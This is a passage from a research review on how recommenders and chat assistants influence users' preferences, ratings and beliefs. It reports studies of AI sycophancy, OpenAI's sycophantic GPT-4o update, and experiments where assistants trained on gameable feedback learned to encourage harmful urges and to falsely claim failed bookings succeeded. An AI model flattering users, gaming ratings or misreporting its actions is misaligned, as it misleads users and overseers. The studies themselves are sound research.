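which the model then scales back to length 1. The number η sets how sensitive the user is. If an item starts out 60° from someone's preferences, it is worth 0.5 to them. With η = 0.5, showing it once raises this to 0.65, and showing it five times raises it to 0.97.

A recommender in this model can therefore achieve high engagement just by finding one item that the user mildly likes and showing it repeatedly. The user's preferences move to the item, so the recommender's score approaches the maximum even though it has learned almost nothing about the user.

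Dean and Morgenstern then design a recommender that keeps users close to their initial preferences. Always showing the closest item fails, because the user gradually moves towards it. The recommender instead chooses at random from several items, with probabilities that balance their pulls on the user. For example, if a listener's taste lies between jazz and folk, at 30° from each, playing both equally often keeps it there on average.

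This works only with some items, because in this model an item pulls hardest when it is 45° from the user's preferences. If jazz and folk are both closer than that and the listener drifts towards jazz, folk pulls harder and brings them back. If both are 60° away, the same drift makes jazz pull harder, and the listener keeps drifting towards it. The platform therefore needs enough suitable content around each user's preferences.

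The guarantee also requires that users become less sensitive to recommendations over time and that the recommender knows their initial preferences. Dean and Morgenstern show that a recommender can in principle infer these preferences from ratings if the items it has shown are varied enough, but they leave the case of noisy ratings to future work.

Their recommender optimises for initial reward, so it can lock people into the preferences they started with. Its guarantee also holds only if preferences change through biased assimilation. Under mere exposure, the same mix of jazz and folk would keep the listener between the two but weaken a full-strength preference by about 13%. Carroll and colleagues try to avoid this dependence by learning from data how preferences change, but they have to assume a choice model to do so.

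A recommender can increase both engagement and variety while steering users' preferences. Curmei and colleagues simulated one that recommends only content in the direction a user's tastes have recently moved. With users who follow the mere-exposure model, it achieved higher engagement and more varied consumption than a standard recommender because it kept changing what they wanted. A company that added variety to its goals as a safeguard could end up rewarding these preference shifts.

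In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) analyse bandit algorithms, which balance showing what has worked before against trying something new. These algorithms assume that tastes are fixed, but in this model users' tastes shift towards what they are shown. Lankireddy and colleagues find that algorithms that rely more on what has worked before can polarise users, even though nobody designed them to change users' tastes.

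### From simulated users to real logs

Carroll and colleagues designed their method for data that platforms already collect, but nobody seems to have published an application of it to real logs. The literature review by Lankireddy and colleagues describes the method but doesn't mention any such application.

The closest work addresses different questions. *Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023) tracks changes in what people choose in real datasets, such as a sudden drop in a reader's interest in children's books. Lankireddy and colleagues point out that it deals mainly with shifts that have outside causes rather than those a recommender produces. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) investigates whether Amazon's book recommendations have made it harder over time for users to change their preferences, which doesn't involve predicting what they would have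 wanted under another policy.

Access is one obstacle. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll and colleagues note that almost all popular platforms keep their recommenders secret and that outside researchers can rarely study them. The platforms have little reason to publish evidence that they manipulate people.

Real logs are also harder to interpret than simulated ones, because the recommender keeps learning during data collection. In the field experiment in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a platform temporarily showed users more of one kind of content, and their feeds stayed different afterwards because the system had learned from their responses. Someone who saw only the later clicks might conclude that the users' tastes had changed, when the system might just have learned about a taste they already had.

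A platform with logs from two ranking algorithms could at least train the model on one set and check how well it predicts users' choices in the other. This would test its forecasts of behaviour, which Carroll and colleagues consider a reasonable source of confidence, but not its estimates of the preferences behind that behaviour. To estimate natural shifts, the platform would also need some users who had seen a nearly random feed. Without them, the baseline would be a forecast for a policy that is missing from the data.

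## Measuring influence in experiments with recommender users

A platform's logs record what people did under one recommender but not what the same people would have done under another. A randomised experiment provides that comparison. If users are randomly assigned to recommender A or B, the two groups start out with the same tastes and habits on average, and changes in fashion affect both. With enough users, any sizeable difference that appears later must come from the recommenders.

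Online companies constantly run such experiments, called A/B tests, to decide whether to release a new version. But an ordinary A/B test doesn't separate a recommender's influence on users from the quality of its recommendations. If group B clicks more after three months, recommender B may be choosing better songs, or it may have changed the listeners.

A test of a few days leaves users little time to change, but it can be misleading about long-term effects. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* gives the example of a search engine whose results get worse. People search more at first, which looks like success, and only later abandon the search engine.

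### Giving both groups the same version

Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe how Google dealt with this problem. They wanted to know whether the ads people see on Google's search page make them more or less inclined to click on later ads. Statistical modelling didn't work, because seasons and software updates could change the immediate effect of a new version by more than the whole learned effect.

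They solved this with a "post-period". When the A/B test ends, both groups get the same version, so any remaining difference in their behaviour must come from what they experienced earlier. A similar period before the test shows whether the groups were alike to begin with.

Suppose a music service has given one group recommender A and another group recommender B for three months. The table shows how many of every 100 recommendations each group would click on today, depending on which recommender it gets now:

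| Past three months | Clicks with A today | Clicks with B today |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender A | 45 | 53 |
| Recommender B | 50 | 60 |

The A/B test compares 45 with 60, a difference of 15 clicks. In the post-period both groups get A, so the comparison is between 45 and 50. The five extra clicks are learned behaviour. If each group has 1,000 listeners and click rates vary between listeners with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of this difference is about 0.9, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 7 clicks.

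A company has to wait until the end of the test for this result. To get results earlier, Hohnhold and colleagues ran a second experiment alongside the first. Each day they gave B, for that day only, to a new random set of users who had otherwise had version A. In the example, these users click 53 times and the users who have had B all along click 60 times, so the learned effect is seven clicks.

The two estimates differ because, in this example, the changed listeners respond especially well to B. Both are correct, but a developer who reports only one should say which recommender the listeners were using.

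Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of Google's ads. In each case, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level. The researchers attribute these shifts to the quality of the ads that users had previously seen or clicked on. Google later cut the number of ads on its mobile search page by about half, although a short A/B test might have favoured showing more.

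The method has limits. Each study took about three months, and the results are averages, which can hide opposite changes. Google also identified users by cookies, small files that people can delete, and some critics wondered whether the measured effects were an artifact of which cookies survived. Hohnhold and colleagues think this unlikely, because ad quality predicted the effects and there is no obvious reason it would predict such an artifact.

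Random assignment also doesn't stop casual listeners from leaving, and their departure would raise the average click rate of the group they left. The service can avoid this by counting everyone it assigned, with zero clicks for those who left. The result then combines the effect on people's behaviour with the effect on whether they stay.

### Four causes of a lasting difference

A post-period can show that a difference has lasted, but not why. Suppose the listeners who had recommender B still click on more jazz once everyone is back on A. They may now enjoy jazz more, which is a change in taste. Or they may enjoy it no more than before but now expect to like musicians they had never heard of, which is a change in beliefs.

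The listeners may also not have changed, while the service has more data about them. Their listening histories now contain more jazz, so recommender A offers them more of it than it offers the other group, even though both groups have the same algorithm. Finally, the listeners may have worked out how the service responds to clicks, and click on jazz so that it will stop offering them pop.

These causes need different responses. A penalty that treats them all as preference shifts would discourage a service from telling people about music they would like, or from learning what they already like.

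### Ratings that follow the prediction

Many services display a predicted rating before people give their own. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, tested the effect of this in three laboratory experiments. In the first two, people rated a television programme immediately after watching it, and their ratings still moved towards the number the system had displayed.

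Over the range tested, the shift in users' ratings was proportional to the distortion in the displayed rating. For illustration, suppose users move their ratings 0.3 stars toward the displayed rating for each star of difference. Someone who would have given three stars but sees a prediction of four gives 3.3. The system's measured error falls from one star to 0.7, so it appears more accurate because it influenced the rating.

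The size of the effect also depended on how reliable people thought the system was. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that the effect isn't just a reaction to seeing a number. People seem to treat the prediction as evidence about the programme, which fits a change in beliefs better than a change in taste. Ratings taken straight after viewing can't show whether the shift lasts.

It may still have lasting effects through the data. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* warns that biased ratings contaminate the data the recommender learns from and make its later recommendations worse. One remedy it explores is an algorithm that corrects the ratings afterwards. Displayed recommendations also affect how much people are willing to pay, according to ERIM's *Understanding the Effects of Recommender Systems on Consumer Views and Behaviors*.

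### Noticing a film and having it recommended

A recommendation draws attention to a film and suggests that it is good. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) separated these two effects on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but doesn't show them. They followed more than 1,000 users for six months.

For each user, the researchers took the 750 films that the site would have ranked highest and divided them at random into three groups. The site could recommend films only from the first group. Films in the second group appeared only in surveys, which asked users how good they expected a film to be. This made users think about the film without telling them that the site recommended it. The third group was a control.

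Users watched 1.2% of the control films. Including a film in a survey raised this share by 0.2 percentage points, while making it eligible for recommendation raised it by 1.8 points, so most of the effect of recommendation came from something other than attention.

The surveys suggest that the effect came from a change in users' beliefs. When users were very unsure about a film, a recommendation made them more certain and moved their expectations towards the site's prediction. Recommendations also raised the chance that users would open a film's details page from 1.2% to 5.7%, while the surveys had no effect on this. Aridor and colleagues probably underestimate the change in beliefs, because users who had already watched a film on a recommendation could no longer say what they expected of it.

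Such changes can outlast the recommendation. Users who watched a film also updated their beliefs about similar films, but seeing a recommendation alone had no such effect. Persuading someone to watch one western could therefore lead them to watch more westerns without changing what they enjoy.

The experiment can't show whether months of recommendations changed anyone's general taste. Every user had films in all three groups, so if a user had come to like westerns more, their viewing would have risen in all three and comparing the groups would not have revealed the change. Detecting it would require randomly assigning users as well as films.

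### A reminder to go to bed

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* reports an experiment in which the recommender kept learning. One of China's largest short-video platforms had 28 celebrities record videos telling viewers that it was late and they should sleep. For about a week in spring 2022, the platform ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of its users. The boost stopped for each user once they had received one of the videos.

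The researchers analysed 100,000 users from each of the treatment and control groups. About 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. The campaign backfired, as late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treatment group that week, and total use was 2.18% higher.

Late-night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later. The effect on total use was about 1% for six weeks and then became undetectable. The campaign had no detectable effect on live-stream viewing, which the video recommender doesn't control.

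Games made up a nearly 4% larger share of recommendations in the treated users' feeds than in the control group's, both during the campaign and over the next eight weeks. The share for books was 2.4% smaller. In general, the categories that gained most were those that celebrity fans already tended to see.

The researchers think the reminders revealed an interest that the recommender had underestimated. It had rarely shown some users celebrity videos, so it had little data showing that they liked them. Once these users responded to a reminder, the recommender changed their feeds.

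To test this against the idea that the reminders worked as advertisements, the researchers split viewing into two parts:

videos played = videos recommended × share of recommended videos that users played.

The first part reflects what the system offers, and the second reflects how people respond. People played a larger share of what they were offered in almost every category, and the increase had no clear relation to celebrity content. Advertising for celebrity content should mainly have raised the response to celebrity videos and similar ones. The researchers instead attribute the increase to better choices of videos within each category.

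This is evidence against a simple advertising effect, but it doesn't rule out a change in taste. If a reminder had made someone fonder of games, they would have watched more of them, and the recommender would have offered more in response. The feed would change in the same way whether the interest was old or new.

The recommender had the most to learn about users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, and the estimated change in feeds was largest for these users. But the differences between groups with different levels of previous exposure were not statistically significant, which weakens this evidence.

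The reported standard errors are also too small, because the calculation counts eight days of one person's behaviour as eight independent observations. Even if the eight days were perfectly correlated, the increases in late-night and total use during the campaign would still be more than four standard errors from zero. The small changes in the feeds are less certain.

The platform could have isolated the effect of what the recommender had learned by saving a copy of each user's profile before the campaign. Afterwards, it could have built some treated users' feeds from the old profile and others' from the new one. Suppose treated users then watched 50 of every 100 videos with the new profile and 44 with the old one, while control users watched 42. Six of the eight extra videos would be due to the updated profile, and two to a change in the users.

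The treatment may also have affected the control group. Both groups' behaviour trains parts of the same recommender, so what it learns from treated users can alter everyone's feed. This would make the measured effect too small, though the researchers expect the error to be limited because only 10% of users were in the treatment group.

Friends can also spread influence between the treatment and control groups. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) adds a social network to a model of users who click less when their opinions drift. The recommender can still affect these users through friends who keep clicking. In an experiment on opinions, treated users could similarly affect their friends in the control group. Assigning whole groups of friends to the same condition would reduce this problem, but it would require many more users.

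### Clicking to train the recommender

People also influence their recommenders on purpose. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player to test whether this affects the feedback people give. They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657. Each person listened to randomly chosen songs in two five-minute sessions. Their clicks didn't change what they heard, so the recommender's model of them couldn't explain any difference in their feedback.

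Half the participants expected personal recommendations at the end. The rest were told that the study was about the music people like in general. Before the second session, some participants were also told that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, some were told that it would give more weight to listening time, and the others were told neither.

People who thought likes and dislikes mattered used them 11.7 times on average, compared with 6.4 times for people who thought listening time mattered. Those who expected personal recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who didn't, and skipped three more songs within the first five seconds.

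What people were told about the algorithm made no significant difference to their average listening time or to how often they skipped songs early. Cen and colleagues had expected people under 35 to be more strategic, but found no consistent difference by age.

One explanation for the results is that participants did what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that people told about listening time gave fewer likes than those told nothing, although their instructions didn't mention likes. But if people were adjusting their likes to get better recommendations, the information should have had a larger effect on those who expected recommendations, and it didn't. The comparison between people who did and didn't expect recommendations is therefore better evidence of strategic behavior, though the promise of recommendations may simply have made people more interested in the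 task.

In a survey afterwards, one participant reported giving a thumbs-up during the experiment to a Blink-182 song they hated, because they wanted to hear more punk. Many described similar behaviour on other platforms, such as ignoring songs they liked so they wouldn't get too many similar ones. Cen and colleagues used ChatGPT to classify the answers, and across ten runs it counted an average of 47% of participants as strategic. This figure is rough, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

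Users' strategic behaviour makes it harder to infer their preferences from clicks. Cen and colleagues point out that a new recommender might get more likes because its suggestions are worse and users are working harder to correct them. A learned user simulator built on the assumption that people choose what they prefer would wrongly represent the extra likes as a change in taste.

### Separating the causes

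None of these four experiments isolates a lasting change in taste. A platform could try to do so by adding further random comparisons to a post-period:

| Possible cause | Comparison to add |
|---|---|
| Updated model of the user | Some people get feeds based on their current profile, others get an identical set of songs |
| Strategic behaviour | Some people learn that their clicks won't affect later recommendations |
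| Changed beliefs | Some people hear a preview of every song before choosing |
| Changed taste | People with different past recommenders choose under all three conditions: identical songs, no later effect and previews |

Suppose listeners who had recommender B click on ten more jazz songs per 100 than those who had A, although everyone now uses A. The gap falls to six when both groups get identical songs, so updated profiles account for four of the ten clicks. It falls to five when listeners also know that their clicks won't count, so strategy accounts for one, and to two when they can also hear previews, so beliefs account for three. The remaining two clicks may reflect a change in taste. Adding the conditions in another order could divide the clicks differently, just as the learned effect in the earlier example was five clicks with one recommender and seven with the other.

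The conditions also have to work as intended. People may not believe that their clicks won't count, or may keep clicking strategically out of habit. Previews are a form of exposure and could themselves change taste. The last two clicks could also come from a cause that isn't in the table, such as a habit of playing jazz at breakfast. A platform could check for this by repeating the comparison months later, or by asking people to choose music outside its app.

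## How agreement and flattery raise the ratings of chat assistants

A recommender learns mostly from clicks, but people rate chat assistants directly, with a thumbs-up or by choosing the better of two answers. An assistant can get high ratings by agreeing with the people who give them. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter people at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for a preference for agreement in RLHF data in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They took about 15,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset of human choices and had GPT-4 note how the answers in each pair differed, for example which was more truthful and which was closer to the user's own views. They then fitted a logistic regression, which in simplified form is

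P(A chosen over B) = σ(β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + …).

Each d is 1 if answer A has more of some feature, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal, and each β is the weight of that feature, estimated from people's choices. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of the choice. No single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points, so even the strongest would raise an answer's chance of being chosen from 50% to only about 56% (a β of about 0.24). But training against a reward model can exploit a small advantage in every answer the model scores.

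### How often assistants take the user's side

It is easier to check whether an assistant wrongly agrees that Nice is the capital of France than whether it wrongly reassures someone who asks if they treated a friend badly. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied assistants' approval of what users had done or planned to do. An assistant can give this approval even while contradicting the user, for example by flattering someone who thinks they did something wrong with the reply that they did what was right for them.

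They tested 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash and seven open-weight models, all of which newer versions have since overtaken. Another language model judged whether each answer explicitly approved of the user's action, explicitly disapproved, or did neither. The endorsement rate is the share of approvals among the answers that took a side:

| Prompts | AI models, average | People |
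|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for personal advice | 87% | 39% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong | 51% | 0% |
| 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions | 47% | No comparison |

Cheng and colleagues summarise these results by saying that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, but the figure is in percentage points. An earlier preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists the rate for each model. On the advice requests, the models' average rate was 48 points above the human rate, which made it more than double. The Reddit result can't be a relative increase because the human rate is zero. The 49 appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, although the 47 has no comparison group.

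The human rate on Reddit is zero because Cheng and colleagues used only posts whose writers the community had condemned. For the advice requests, the human answers came from professional columnists and popular Reddit comments, which may be blunter than what a friend would say.

The endorsement rate also excludes replies that took no explicit side, which made up between 57% and 86% of the replies to advice requests, depending on the model. Calculated over all replies, the preprint's figures give approval rates of about 25% for the models and 12% for people, and disapproval rates of about 3% for the models and 19% for people. Much of the gap in endorsement rates therefore comes from how rarely the models disapproved.

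### What agreement does to people and their ratings

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States to find out how agreement affects people. In two of them, participants imagined they had written a Reddit post and read a reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. In one post, a man had told relatives about his wife's pregnancy at his brother's house at Christmas, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage.

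In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. Its instructions were either to regard the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable or to regard them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

The table gives the estimated effect of agreement compared with disagreement. Trust is on a scale from 0 to 7 and the other measures are on scales from 1 to 7:

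| Measure | Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | Imagined conflict, "human" or "AI" source | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in its ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
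| Wish to use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People who were told they were right were less willing to apologise or change their behaviour, and they rated the response higher. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had been criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had been told they were right.

A warm, informal style made no significant difference to how right participants felt. When they thought the advice came from an AI, they trusted the source less and rated the advice lower, but it influenced them just as much as when they thought it came from a person.

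The experiments compared an assistant that took the user's side with one that took the opposite side. They included no neutral assistant, and Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as approval. The 0.46-point difference in quality ratings could therefore be a bonus for agreement, a penalty for criticism or some of each. The agreeable version was realistic, in that ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5 endorsed users' actions about as often when given the same conversation histories.

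Cheng and colleagues describe the effect as distorted judgement. That description is easier to defend for the imagined conflicts than for the real ones, because they chose real conflicts in which reasonable people could take either side. Some participants may have been in the right, and the critical assistant may have talked them into feeling guilty.

The results also don't show why the ratings rose. People may enjoy agreement, or the assistant may have changed their judgement by convincing them that they were right, which made answers that agreed with them seem more accurate. Researchers could test whether people's judgement changed by having both groups rate the same new answer about their conflict after the conversation, similar to the post-period in Google's advertising experiments.

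### Whether people notice

Asking people how much an assistant influenced them works only if they can tell. In the live experiment, 7% of people who talked to the agreeable assistant and 8% of those who talked to the critical one described their assistant as objective or unbiased in written comments. Few people volunteered an opinion on this, but there is no sign that users of the agreeable assistant noticed its bias.

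People were better at noticing influence in an experiment reported in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026). In the experiment, 240 American investors ranked three drug companies' shares, discussed them with an AI and ranked them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned it in advance. For half the participants, it also connected its arguments to facts about their lives, such as their job, income and household. Everyone received the same evidence about the companies.

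With these personal arguments, 59% of people changed their ranking, compared with 35% without them. People also felt more influenced with the arguments (5.20 versus 4.46 on a seven-point scale), so on average their reports rose when the AI's influence did. But they had ranked the shares beforehand, and the screen showed their original ranking next to the AI's during the conversation. Someone who asks for advice about a quarrel usually has no such record of what they first thought.

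The AI's ranking influenced people even when they noticed its influence. The participants whose first rankings differed most from the AI's moved the most towards it, although they thought its ranking was less correct. They had more room to move, but their shift shows that people can follow advice they doubt.

The extra influence didn't improve the AI's ratings either. The average quality rating was 5.86 with personal arguments and 5.92 without them. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.4 to +0.3, which excludes a gain as large as the 0.46 points that agreement added in the real conflicts. Training on these ratings would therefore have done little to reinforce the personal arguments, but a developer who monitored only the ratings would have missed their influence.

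In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan (2026) found that people who trusted an assistant more were more persuaded by it and relied on it more. In this experiment, 407 people considered a fictional problem they knew nothing about, and the assistant argued against the experts' recommendation. But neither personalisation nor a warm manner worked by raising trust, so the link may just mean that people who trust an assistant are easier to persuade, or that people trust an assistant more once it has convinced them.

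Findings are also mixed on whether personalisation makes AI more persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study that found a significant advantage for messages tailored to people's psychology and another that found only small effects. The evidence that agreement raises ratings is therefore much stronger than the evidence that persuasion in general does.

Another way to test whether people object to influence is to tell them about it afterwards. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose a book with an AI's help and could keep it or take a dollar instead. They then learned which products were sponsored and chose again between the book and the dollar. Among participants whose AI had tried to persuade them, the share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points. Some may have changed their opinion of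 the book, and others may just have been annoyed at being tricked. A rating collected before the disclosure would have missed both reactions.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI, the new version of GPT-4o validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company released it over 24 and 25 April. By 27 April it had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

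In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI blamed itself for focusing too much on short-term feedback and not considering how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users.

OpenAI published a fuller account on 2 May. Besides adding the reward for thumbs-up clicks, the update had changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

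A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs, while a flattering answer scores 0.8 and 0.9. If thumbs make up a share w of the total reward, the honest answer's lead is

0.2(1 − w) − 0.4w = 0.2 − 0.6w.

The honest answer leads by 0.08 when w is 20%, but the flattering answer leads by 0.04 when w is 40%, so training starts to reinforce the flattering answer. Neither signal has changed, and the main one still scores the honest answer higher.

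Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned with its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but its pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. It decided to trust the users' reaction over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

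The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which OpenAI had just added to the reward. A model that has learned to earn more thumbs-ups will tend to do well on a test that counts them, whether it earns them with better help or with flattery. The testers could disagree with the users because they were instead judging whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended.

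This is the best-known case of user ratings contributing to sycophancy in a widely used product, but it isn't a controlled experiment. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account includes figures for the effect of the thumbs reward. The company also saw cases where memory made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so in general. To measure how much the thumbs reward contributed, OpenAI would have to train the same model with every other change but without that reward.

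### Approval ratings for Claude

*Who's in Charge?*, the study of Claude conversations mentioned earlier, uses the term "disempowerment potential" for the risk that a conversation will distort someone's beliefs, value judgements or actions. This category is broader than sycophancy but overlaps with it. Flattering confirmation was the most common way Claude risked distorting people's beliefs, while outright invention was rare.

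The researchers used language models to rate 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, so that nobody had to read them. On a set of conversations that people also rated, more than 95% of the models' ratings were within one step of the human rating on a four-step scale.

A severe risk of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,100 of the 1.5 million. Severe risks of distorted value judgements and of distorted actions were each rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. At an assumed 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations a day with a severe risk of distorted beliefs.

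About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with about 5% for health and less than 1% for software development. In the severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were prophets or that relatives and intelligence agencies were conspiring against them. Users typically asked for confirmation, got it and built further claims on it.

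The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, a user appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018%, a user appeared to have acted in a way that didn't fit their values. Some users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low because they include only people who mentioned the result in the same conversation.

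The above-average approval mentioned earlier comes from a separate set of conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, not from the week of conversations, which doesn't show what users thought of them. Approval was above average for all three kinds of distortion when the risk was at least moderate. In a test on artificial prompts, a model trained to judge which answers were helpful, honest and harmless sometimes preferred the answer with more disempowerment potential. Replacing users' ratings with such a model would therefore not reliably stop the feedback from rewarding these answers.

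### Who rates, and when

Differences in thumbs-up rates are hard to interpret, partly because few users rate anything and those who do have chosen to. Suppose an assistant agrees with users in 1,000 conversations and disagrees with them in another 1,000, and that 600 users are satisfied in each group. If 4% of satisfied users click thumbs-up, each group produces 24 thumbs-ups. Suppose also that 4% of dissatisfied users click thumbs-down after a disagreement, but only 2% do so after a friendly, agreeable answer. Disagreement then gets 16 thumbs-downs and agreement gets 8. Thumbs-ups make up 60% of the ratings for disagreement and 75% for agreement, although users were equally satisfied with both.

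Randomly assigning users to an agreeable or a critical assistant would not remove selection bias from the ratings, because users would still decide whether to give one. A developer could instead ask a random sample of users for a rating and try to get an answer from nearly all of them. Cheng and colleagues avoided this bias by requiring every participant to rate the assistant.

Self-selection also makes trends harder to interpret. In the rated Claude conversations, disempowerment potential became more common over the year, particularly after May 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 were released. But different kinds of users may have started leaving ratings, or users may have come to trust AI more. The researchers don't attribute the rise to any model.

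People who come looking for agreement may give higher ratings, but the topic of a conversation could also affect both the risk and the rating. A programmer quickly finds out if code doesn't run, while someone with a theory about their partner's motives may never find out that it was wrong. If people rate relationship advice more generously than code for this reason, risky conversations will get above-average ratings simply because more of them are about relationships. Comparing ratings within each topic would remove this part of the difference.

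In the experiments on agreement, ratings rose even though the answers were assigned at random, which makes a causal explanation more plausible. But the experiments used a few everyday conflicts and an assistant instructed to take sides, so they don't show how much of the difference in Claude's ratings was caused by its answers.

People's standards can also change between ratings. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas on two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. Most of the ideas came from an AI, but each researcher also rated one human-written idea both times without being told that it would come up again.

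The two ratings of this repeated idea agreed only moderately, with a reliability of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement. One person's score would have to change by about 4.4 points out of 10 before anyone could be confident that their opinion had really changed. The average score rose by 0.44 points, which was not statistically significant.

Zhang and colleagues also used the first ratings to tune the system that selected the AI's ideas. The tuned system agreed better with those ratings, but its apparent gains disappeared once they adjusted for the change in the repeated idea's score. Similarly, if a new version of a chat assistant raises the average rating from 7.0 to 7.4, but the rating of an unchanged reference answer also rises by 0.4, the higher average is not evidence that the assistant improved.

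The AI may cause some of this drift. In Zhang and colleagues' study, participants read a series of AI-generated ideas between their two ratings of the human-written one, and the researchers couldn't rule out that this changed their standards. A reference answer shows that standards have changed, but finding out whether the AI changed them requires a second group of raters who haven't used it.

Users may also have good reasons for liking an assistant that decides things for them. *Who's in Charge?* notes that the higher approval could reflect a robust human desire to defer. Patients defer to doctors without necessarily losing control of their lives, and someone who finds it hard to write a letter of condolence may be grateful for a complete draft. Deferring is harmful when it leads to false beliefs or to choices the person wouldn't stand by. A thumbs-up given at the time can't show whether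 this happened, but asking users a month later whether they regret sending the letter might.

### Testing for sycophancy before release

Since ratings can reward sycophancy, developers need to test for it separately. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks. It also promised to block a release over problems with a model's behaviour or personality even if A/B tests looked good. Cheng and colleagues want regulators to be able to require similar audits, using measures such as the endorsement rate Cheng's team used.

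Such a test is cheap to run because it needs no users. The developer gives the model a fixed set of prompts and has another model classify the answers. But the choice of prompts can change the result greatly. In the preprint, among answers that took a side, Claude endorsed the user's actions in 79% of those to advice requests and 29% of those to harmful statements. GPT-5 took a side on only 8% of the harmful statements, so its 57% endorsement rate there covers a small share of its answers.

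A test for flattery can also reward excessive criticism. A model that told everyone they were in the wrong would get a perfect score on the Reddit posts, because the community judged the poster to be in the wrong in all 2,000. Adding posts where the community sided with the poster would expose such a model. Long conversations need their own tests, because in most of the Claude conversations that risked distorting beliefs, the risk grew as the conversation went on.

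Even a good test of this kind measures only what the model writes. Measuring how the answers affect people requires human participants, as in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which covers public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. Rahman and colleagues recommend recording people's decisions before and after they talk to an assistant and reporting the change alongside their ratings. In their experiment, the ratings alone would not have indicated that the personal arguments had changed anyone's mind.

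## What happens when language models are trained on feedback they can influence

People rate an assistant higher when it takes their side, but the assistants in the experiments on agreement did not learn from those ratings. In 2024, Williams and colleagues trained chat assistants for many rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Some or all of these users gave gameable feedback, meaning that an assistant could get their approval with harmful or misleading replies.

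### Four settings

In each round, the assistant had new conversations with simulated users, whose situations Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written in advance. Another language model rated every reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. Williams and colleagues counted the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the assistant to give more replies like the best ones and fewer like the worst, then used the updated assistant in the next round.

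The main assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. Apart from some of the advice conversations, it behaved well at the start. It then learned the following:

| Setting | The simulated conversation | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Users describe an urge to drink, gamble or steal, and want encouragement | To encourage them and leave out the consequences |
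| Booking | The booking tool fails, and users can't see the error | To claim success, avoid the subject or talk users out of booking |
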